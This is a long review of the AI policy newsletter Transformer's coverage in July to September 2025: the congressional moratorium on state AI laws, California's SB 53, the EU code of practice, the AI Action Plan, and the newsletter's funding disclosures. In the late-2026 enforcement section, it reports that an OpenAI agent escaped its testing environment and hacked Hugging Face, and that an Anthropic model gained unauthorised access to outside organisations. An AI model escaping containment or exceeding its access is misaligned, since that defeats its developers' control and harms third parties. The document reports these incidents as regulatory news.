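# Transformer newsletter, July to September 2025: the moratorium vote, the AI Action Plan, the EU code of practice, AI super PACs and SB 53

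## What Transformer is and how it worked in the summer of 2025

Transformer is a newsletter on the politics and policy of artificial intelligence. Its editor is Shakeel Hashim, a London journalist who once worked at The Economist, and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds reporting on AI. Its main product is Transformer Weekly, a Friday briefing that opens with a short analysis of one story and lists the rest of the week's news. In the third quarter of 2025, the briefing followed an attempt in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI, two long official documents (the EU code of practice and the White House's AI Action Plan), the arrival of substantial campaign money from AI investors, and SB 53, a California bill on the most capable AI models, which became law at the end of September.

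Transformer began as a private weekly summary, which Hashim sent for about a year to hundreds of people who worked on AI in government, universities and non-profits. He opened it to everyone in 2024. In his launch post, he said it was for policymakers, and people close to policy, who didn't have time to keep up with each week's proposals, product launches and op-eds. The newsletter would be "unashamedly opinionated", as he thought The Economist was. He believed that AI was a very big deal, that it needed regulation and that the people with power over it needed more scrutiny. He also promised to aim for complete accuracy and to correct his mistakes. It is therefore fairer to judge the newsletter on whether its facts are right and its judgements held up than on whether it takes a side.

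It is easier to establish how many people read Transformer than who they are. In its April 2025 job notice, Hashim said its subscribers included senior American and British officials and leaders of every major AI company, and that he hoped for 40,000 subscribers within a year. A year later, Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience* put the total at just over 11,000 and set a new target of 20,000 by the end of 2026. The claim about important readers comes from a job advertisement, but the 2025 notice also lists citations in The New York Times, Politico and Axios, which give the claim some support.

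### A weekly issue before and after the relaunch

The July issues all have the same structure. The headline comes from the lead item, and a line beneath it previews three more stories. Hashim then explains the week's main event and gives his opinion of it, writing a few hundred words in the first person. The next section, "The discourse", quotes politicians, executives and researchers. It is followed by lists covering policy, influence (mostly lobbying and advocacy), industry, job moves and "Best of the rest". Most list entries summarize another outlet's story in a sentence or two, so the word "reportedly" appears often. Any interviews Hashim did himself are mostly in the lead item.

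The tone is chatty and sometimes self-mocking. Transformer's 4 July issue, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, opens with Hashim admitting that he had embarrassed himself. That Monday he had complained online that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight, and within a day they had won one. He then argues that the win was smaller than it looked.

Transformer led with policy on 4 July, 11 July (*What the EU code of practice actually requires*), 25 July (*Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*), in early September (*SB 53 might actually pass*) and on 12 September (*What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*). It led with OpenAI in at least four other issues: 18 July (*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*), 8 August (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*), later in August (*GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*) and 3 October (*OpenAI's descent into slop*). The 3 October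 issue also reported that California's governor had signed the state's AI bill.

Transformer was mostly a one-person operation until September, by Hashim's description. He announced the change in a relaunch post in the second week of that month. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, and Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her first piece covered the fight over the California bill. Jamie Condliffe, who had worked at The New York Times and MIT Technology Review, took charge of a new section for outside opinion, which opened with an article by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar on how to test AI systems. Freelancers wrote reported features on chip smuggling and on AI's use of energy and water.

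Transformer had published some longer pieces before the relaunch. The April job notice listed features and explainers among the newsletter's regular work, and a month before the relaunch, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (Hashim, 2025) made a stand-alone argument against selling advanced chips to China. After the relaunch, Transformer published more of these pieces and had more people working on them. The weekly issue continued with a new layout that included a three-line summary at the top, a section on research, and a list of the site's other articles. Writers now signed the longer items. On 12 September, Hashim signed the lead and Jackson signed an item on a British infrastructure deal. Hashim also signed a later lead in *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*. The bylines showed readers whose opinion they were reading, which had rarely been unclear when Hashim wrote nearly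 everything.

### Who pays, and what the rules are

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money reaches the newsletter through Tarbell. The foundation funds a great deal of research and advocacy on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, so it has an interest in many of the arguments that Transformer covers. In an early grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, a scheme for early-career journalists that grew into the present organisation. It filed the grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

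Hashim himself was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Much of the money and many of the staff in AI safety have come from that movement. He had also advised several AI safety organisations on communications. He disclosed both facts in the launch post, along with the Open Philanthropy money, but did not name the organisations he had advised. When he later credited particular advocacy groups with a victory in Congress, readers could not tell whether any of them had been clients. He also sits on Tarbell's leadership team, according to Transformer's About page, so the newsletter is less separate from its publisher than the words "editorially independent" might suggest.

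The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* attacks Tarbell's fellowship, which pays the salaries of reporters in other newsrooms, over its funding. Its main evidence is that the fellows often wrote about AI safety, regulation and harms. That is weak evidence of influence, since people who apply for a fellowship in AI journalism presumably want to write about these subjects anyway, and the article contains no case of a donor changing a story. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that funders have no editorial control. A better, narrower question for Transformer is whether readers learned about the money when it was relevant to what they were reading.

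Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, dated 8 September 2025, the week of the relaunch, bars funders from choosing stories or seeing them before publication. Writers must disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. They must disclose romantic and financial conflicts but not friendships, which are common in a field as small as AI policy. Corrections must state what changed and when, and a serious error in an emailed issue must also be corrected in a later one. Anyone an article criticises gets the claims in advance and a chance to answer. The text uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation had not yet adopted on 8 September, so someone has edited it since without changing the date. The wording in force that autumn may have been slightly different.

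### The Future of Life Institute's money

The issues of 25 July and 12 September came before and after that policy, and both quote Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. In September, Hashim added a sentence in brackets saying that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. He included no such note in July, when he quoted Kleinman three times on the White House's AI plan.

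This is notable because Tarbell already had the Future of Life Institute's backing months before the July issue. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025), a grant page dated 1 February 2025, records a recommended grant of $150,000. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a third-party directory, dates the institute's support to 2024. The two dates may mark different moments or different grants.

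Two facts soften this point. First, the grant was for Tarbell Grants, which pay established journalists elsewhere to report on harms from AI, so it did not fund Transformer. The separation was not complete, because according to the April job notice, the role included spending a tenth of the time on other Tarbell projects, such as assessing grants to newsrooms. Second, Tarbell's list of donors was public, and the same notice linked to it. A curious reader could have found the connection, but most readers of a Friday email will not look up a publisher's donors.

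The omission probably didn't come from a general indifference to disclosure, either. Later in the July issue, Hashim mentioned an investigation into the defence company Anduril's lobbying in Britain and told readers that Tarbell had paid for it. He seems to have made a habit of disclosing Tarbell's own spending before he made a habit of disclosing where its money came from. The July issue fell short of the standard that Transformer wrote down six weeks later, while the September issue met it. Two issues are not many, but the difference is what one would expect if the relaunch had made a loose practice stricter.

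There is little sign that the funding biased the analysis. In July Hashim judged the White House plan more favorably than Kleinman, who called it "at best a start". In September Hashim agreed with the direction of Kleinman's complaint about a Senate bill but wrote that Kleinman was perhaps overstating the bill's effect. A subtler worry is the choice of sources, which a disclosure line does not address. All four people whom Hashim quoted by name in his July analysis of the plan work for groups on the safety or oversight side of the debate.

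Corrections look much the same before and after. A dated note at the end of the July issue corrects the name of an advocacy group and changes the buyer of a start-up from Anthropic to Amazon. In September, Hashim told readers that a piece from the previous week had wrongly said the California bill had passed the state Assembly.

### The quarter's events, and what kind of evidence they left

- 1 July 2025: the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).
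- 10 July: the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the subject of Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.
- 23 July: the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which Carvao (2025), in *What Trump’s AI Action Plan Means for US Tech Leadership*, described the same day.
- 25 August: AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign network with more than $100m, as Hashim reported in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*.
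- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, announced in Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

Preemption is one of two ideas that run through these events. In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Congress usually puts a federal rule in place of the state rules it displaces, but a moratorium can suspend state laws without replacing them. This mattered because Congress had passed no general AI law, while the states had more than 150 AI laws on the books in July, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). The issue remained open after the Senate's vote. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that SB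 53 might become a template for other states, as long as Washington did not preempt it.

The other is the difference between a law and a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act is a law that binds companies supplying general-purpose models in Europe. The code of practice creates no new obligations, as Paul, Weiss explained, but gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting the Act's. A company that refuses to sign still has to comply and must show this some other way. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the Act's rules on these models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The American Action Plan sets out what the administration means to do and what it recommends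 to federal agencies. It is neither a law nor a code, and it does not require AI companies to test their models.

Hashim's coverage rested on three kinds of evidence, each with a different risk of error. Reports of a legislative fight depend on what participants tell journalists about private conversations. Anyone can check how the Senate voted, but the reasons are much harder to establish. In the 4 July issue, Hashim relied on Politico for one senator's motive and on the conservative lawyer Mike Davis's own account of having spoken to the president. Readers can check Hashim's description of an official document against the text, but his judgement of what the text will do in practice is more doubtful. Early reports of campaign money depend on announcements. The figure of more than $100m came with the launch of Leading the Future, before the network had spent the money on any race. Super PACs,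 which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, must later report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. The network's non-profits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, need not publish their donors.

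## Reporting on legislation: the state-law moratorium and SB 53

The moratorium was part of the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Under the Byrd rule, such bills may contain only budgetary matters. In early June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop regulating AI to get certain federal broadband grants. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* covered the redraft and the opposition to it. The Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected too, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to remove the provision. Hashim wondered whether lawmakers would regret proposing it.

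### How the deal fell apart

According to Transformer's 4 July issue, Republican governors and prominent state senators came out against the ban in the last weekend of June. That Sunday, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the moratorium earlier that month, agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the committee's chair. Under the deal, the ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of creators' likenesses. Politico reported that she also hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act.

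That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership on Monday, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Mike Davis reportedly began phoning Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment, which passed 99–1.

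Other sources support the public parts of this account. The law firm Mintz records the same vote, and Blackburn's statement that Monday gave much the same reason for her reversal. She said the wording could still let technology companies exploit children and creators, and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state laws. It is harder to tell what changed her mind, because the legal analysis, the lobbying and the phone calls all came within about a day. Hashim wrote only that without the safety groups she "may not have changed her mind", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

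### Whose victory was it?

Hashim admitted with an "Oops" that he had written the safety groups off a day too early, but he argued that he had still been partly right. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium as long as she thought it spared children and creators, and many of the groups on her side also cared mostly about child safety and other near-term harms. He therefore counted the vote as a win for "anti-tech groups" and not particularly for AI safety. He also bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws like SB 1047, the California bill on extreme risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

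The reading of Blackburn is convincing, but she was one senator. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley had said in June that the provision "better be out". Hashim did not say who else was ready to defect, or why. The 99 votes to strike don't reveal much about who opposed the moratorium, because once Cruz had given up, a senator who liked it had little reason to vote for it. "Anti-tech" doesn't describe all the opponents either. Greene complained about the rise of the machines, but also about Washington overriding the states.

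The same events support a more generous reading. People who worry about extreme risks found the flaw in the text and alerted the right offices within a day. This protected SB 53, which a moratorium would have put in jeopardy. The writer Jason Hausenloy, whom Hashim quoted in the same issue, thought the proposal had awakened "a new, populist coalition". Hashim worried that such allies would be missing whenever their interests differed from those of the safety groups. That is a fair concern about the next fight, but the safety groups still deserve credit for this win.

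### Later attempts at preemption

Hashim expected Republicans to try again, and they did. His 19 September issue quoted Cruz as saying the moratorium was "not at all dead". Another Republican, Darrell Issa, warned that preemption "without a solution" would be poorly received. In December, Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating it.

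Blackburn's conduct in 2026 supports Hashim's account. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) cited an Axios report that she was leading the drafting of a deal with the White House. Under the deal, Congress would suspend the states' AI rules for three years and, in return, pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. The same concerns had led her to negotiate with Cruz a year earlier.

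His bet looks weaker. The nearest thing to a test is a draft bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it preempted state laws on AI development, which is fairly close to the narrow moratorium Hashim had imagined. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes resistance from labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats, some of it within hours. These critics feared for consumer protections, which suggests that it is hard to write a ban that touches only extreme-risk laws, or at least to convince people that it does. The comparison is imperfect, because the draft also required twice-yearly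 audits of the leading developers, and an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

The terms on offer have also changed. In 2025 Cruz offered no federal safety rules in exchange for the moratorium. Citing a Reuters story, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. The talks were going badly, and Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's lead Democrat, had made her concerns public. Still, that senators were discussing safety rules as part of a preemption bill suggests that AI safety had some influence of its own in Congress.

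The best recent evidence for Hashim's pessimism comes from Utah, a conservative state. Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, just the kind Hashim had in mind, died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The defeat does not seem to have hurt Fiefia much politically, because he went on to unseat a sitting state senator.

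### SB 53 from July to September

SB 53 began as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the California Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May. Its author, Scott Wiener, rewrote it in July, and Transformer's 11 July issue described the result as an even lighter version of the EU's code of practice. Developers that had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most serious incidents. The trade group Chamber of Progress already opposed it. Transformer told readers on 5 September that the bill had "already cleared the Senate", but the Senate had passed only the earlier text and would have to vote again.

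By then the Assembly had cut the bill back. Celia Ford covered the cuts in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, which emphasised the loss of independent audits. Without them, she wrote, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The analysis that lawmakers received for their 11 September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), has a longer list of changes made since the committee passed the bill in July. These are the main ones:

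| | July version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for a "large" developer | $100m | $500m |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10m | $1m |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to the definition of a developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

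The industry's objections changed along with the bill. The year before, investors and trade groups had attacked SB 1047 for making companies liable for catastrophic harm. Ford reported that companies now complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. She heard this second-hand ("we're told"), because the companies were mostly complaining in private to Wiener's office. For an on-the-record response to the complaints, she quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, which she described as an advocacy non-profit. She should have told readers that the committee analysis lists Encode, under its older name, as one of the bill's three sponsors.

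OpenAI made its main request openly on 11 August, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ford called this a "free pass" for companies that met "looser" rules. The code is looser on publication, as Ford noted, since signers need not publish their safety frameworks in full. But the description is a little unfair, because Transformer had described the code in July as the heavier of the two sets of rules. Lehane got very little of what he asked for. The signed law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of California's only for incident reports, and only if the state has approved that standard as at least equivalent. It gives no credit for signing the EU code.

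Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month. Transformer asked every other frontier developer to do the same and reported on 12 September that none had. Meta tentatively endorsed it the week after. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day.

Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had just left his job as a White House AI adviser, had told Ford he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would be law by the end of September. Newsom signed it on 29 September. One correct forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but this one was harder than predicting only that Newsom would sign, since he had until mid-October. Transformer gave his deadline as 15 October and later as 12 October, while California Policy Center's *2025 Bills CPC Is Watching on the Governor's Desk* (2025) gave it as 13 October.

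### What the law requires, and of whom

The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a short report with each new model of that size, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

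A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models. The framework covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

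Transformer rightly stressed that companies must obey their own frameworks, but it said less about how much freedom they have in writing them. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but sets no standard for any of them, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. If both had released a new model above the threshold that week, OpenAI would have had all of these duties, with a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. xAI would have had to publish the short report and file any incident reports, but not write a framework, and it would have faced no civil penalty, because that clause applies only to large developers. xAI's place in the lower tier is debatable,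 since the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies might count towards its total. Anthropic had far more than $500m in revenue but was not on LawAI's list, because it was not publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Ford had named Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI as companies big enough for the law to cover. She mentioned the computing test, but not that some of the four might fail it.

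That test now looks like the law's weakest point. In October 2025 the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that it expected advances in technology might push many models over the threshold in the coming years. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

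A single model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, subject to the law. Its safety staff could then report dangers from its smaller models too, because the whistleblower chapter covers general-purpose models of any size. But the framework and the reports are compulsory only for models above the threshold, so a Claude model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside the law's main requirements. The July version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. Now the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to act on them to change the definition.

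### Two errors, one of them uncorrected

Both of Transformer's pieces of 5 September originally said that the Assembly had passed SB 53, but it was still amending the bill that day. An Assembly committee's 11–1 vote a week earlier may have caused the confusion. Transformer corrected both pieces the same day.

The other, more serious error is in Transformer's 3 October issue, which announced the signing and said the law extended whistleblower protections to "independent contractors, and other external collaborators". The wording was almost unchanged from Ford's article a month earlier. It may have been right when she wrote it, but the committee analysis of 11 September lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. The signed text confirms this. It protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.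 Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's existing rules. LawAI reads the Act as leaving contractors out, though it thinks a full-time contractor on a long engagement might persuade a court that they were really an employee. Transformer updated the 3 October issue to add a disclosure about its funding, but the sentence on contractors is still there.

Ford had argued that, without audits, enforcement would depend on insiders. According to LawAI, AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and safety evaluations, so the law's whistleblower protections leave out some of the people most likely to notice a problem. Even employees get limited help. LawAI says the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for one with revenue above $500m, although a whistleblower can also sue. Tech Policy Press'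 *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that such lawsuits will be slow and expensive, partly because the law is unclear about what a successful whistleblower can recover.

### From "rather distant" to "can get things done"

In July Hashim wrote that when safety groups lacked stronger allies, success "still looks rather distant". In October he called SB 53 a sign that "AI safety advocates can get things done". He did not mention his July view, although SB 53 was a good test of it. The law addresses extreme risks and offers nothing specific to parents or performers, but it passed by wide margins.

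The two statements can be reconciled because Hashim's July warning was about Congress, where the safety groups had helped to stop a bill but had yet to pass one. In California they had allies, and the committee analysis describes a large coalition that included labor and civil society groups as well as Anthropic. SB 53 also followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, and by September it had lost the audits and most of the maximum fine. Hashim acknowledged that companies had watered it down but still called it "a meaningful step", which seems right for California.

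## Reading official documents: the EU code of practice and America's AI Action Plan

Hashim had one day to read the EU code of practice before his 11 July issue, and two days to read America's AI Action Plan before his 25 July issue. He could work out what each document required in that time, but he couldn't yet know whether companies would comply or officials would act, so his verdicts on both were partly forecasts.

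### The code, step by step

The code has three chapters, two of which apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. According to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter commits companies to keep documentation of their models up to date, provide relevant information from it and protect its quality and security. The copyright chapter commits them to a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of having their work mined for data. According to BCLP, another law firm, they must also take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright and give rights holders a way to complain.

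The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments. They apply only to the few companies whose models might pose "systemic risk", which in the AI Act means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose one of these companies is about to release a model clearly stronger than its last.

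The company first needs a safety framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release and send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

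The company must then assess the model's risks. It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other risks itself. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has promised not to continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem.

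Independent evaluators must also test the model, and they normally get at least 20 business days. A company that searched early and found nobody qualified can go ahead without them, but it must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty. A company can also skip independent testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the whole process or that reached the market before the code came out.

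By release day the company owes the AI Office a report on its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. If the model later contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
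- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The clock starts when the company learns of its model's involvement.

### The 11 July issue against the text

Transformer's account, headlined *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, was less complete than the headline suggested. Hashim accurately listed the four compulsory risks and the duties to write and follow a framework, assess risks before deployment, and report serious incidents. But he gave no deadlines and left out the promise not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable, which is arguably the most demanding line in the chapter.

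Hashim explained the rule on outside evaluators by quoting Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, who said companies needed them if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market". This makes the exemption from outside evaluation sound broader than it is. A company may compare its new model only with one it knows well, including its architecture and safeguards, and the new model must not score noticeably higher on the relevant benchmarks. The older model will usually be one of the company's own. A company can't skip outside evaluation just because a rival already sells an equally dangerous model.

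The item gave more space to the code's critics than to its contents. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, complained that companies had won "unilateral discretion" over identifying risks and setting thresholds. It was mostly right about thresholds, since each company writes its own tiers and judges its own results, but it overstated the case on identifying risks, because no signatory can drop any of the four the code names. "Unilateral" is also not quite accurate, because the AI Office sees the company's full reasoning and can now challenge it, although the company does not need its approval before a release.

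Hashim reported Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, another policy group, as noting that companies need only "publish" their model reports after deployment. That is slightly inaccurate. The full report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and is due by the day of release, though the office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it hands over an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Farrell's underlying worry was still sound, because even a punctual report can arrive on launch day, too late for anyone to check it before release. He also called the public side of the code "underwhelming", because companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks with sensitive parts removed. The code requires even those summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

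A group of EU lawmakers objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas". The final text doesn't show what earlier drafts contained, but it makes the four named risks compulsory and lists threats to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes as examples for companies to consider. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the code a disproportionate burden, though the safety chapter applies to only a handful of very large companies.

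Hashim also told readers that the code "still isn't final", because the Commission and the member states had yet to approve it. Approval was indeed pending, but his wording suggests that the text might still change, when the drafters had already finished it. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, still had to judge whether the code was good enough to use, and they later confirmed that it was.

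### Mistral's signature and Meta's refusal

Hashim wrote that the big question was whether companies would sign the code. Politico had just reported that the French developer Mistral would. He concluded that this made it "much harder" for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to push back.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several small European firms. Meta is not on the list. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which had called the copyright provisions an overreach, signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models Transformer described in September as catching up with the best American ones, are not on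 the list either.

Three of the four companies Hashim named signed the code and Meta did not, but there is little evidence that the three signed because Mistral had. The 11 July issue contains a better explanation for Anthropic. That week the company had proposed rules requiring frontier developers to write a safety framework and publish summaries of their tests, which is a good part of what the code involves. Its decision to sign, which Transformer noted two weeks later, can't have been hard. Companies also had a practical reason to sign, since the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. And they could sign while still criticising the rules. When Google announced that it would sign, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law.

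### How the rules work in late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The office began using these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator, took the requests to mean that the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, the office is judging Meta by the voluntary code too, and Meta has gained less by refusing to sign than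 it seemed to in 2025.

Two incidents that summer were a harder test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews story, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information. The German wire service dpa-AFX also reported the requests, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The code's safety chapter deals with all three.

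Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The code is clearer, because its signatories, including both companies, promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to isolate models so that they cannot escape. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act, not the code. The critics whom Hashim quoted in July 2025 had worried mainly about what companies could release without checks, whereas the trouble in the OpenAI case started during testing.

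Enforcement also depends on staffing, and the Commission's new enforcement team had 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The only steps reported so far are requests for information.

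### "Surprisingly encouraging"

Hashim had expected the Trump administration's plan to ignore the risks of AI. In Transformer's 25 July issue he called it "surprisingly encouraging" compared with "the regulatory apocalypse many feared". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) met that low standard and contains the four provisions he praised, though a couple are weaker than he described, or different.

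The first is research. The White House wanted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to lead a programme on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), control and resistance to attack. Its stated reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. That fits with Charlie Bullock of LawAI telling Hashim that people liked the plan because it didn't treat safety and innovation as conflicting.

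The plan also gave a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, "in partnership with" their developers. It would also check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Hashim mentioned only CAISI's work on standards and the science of evaluation.

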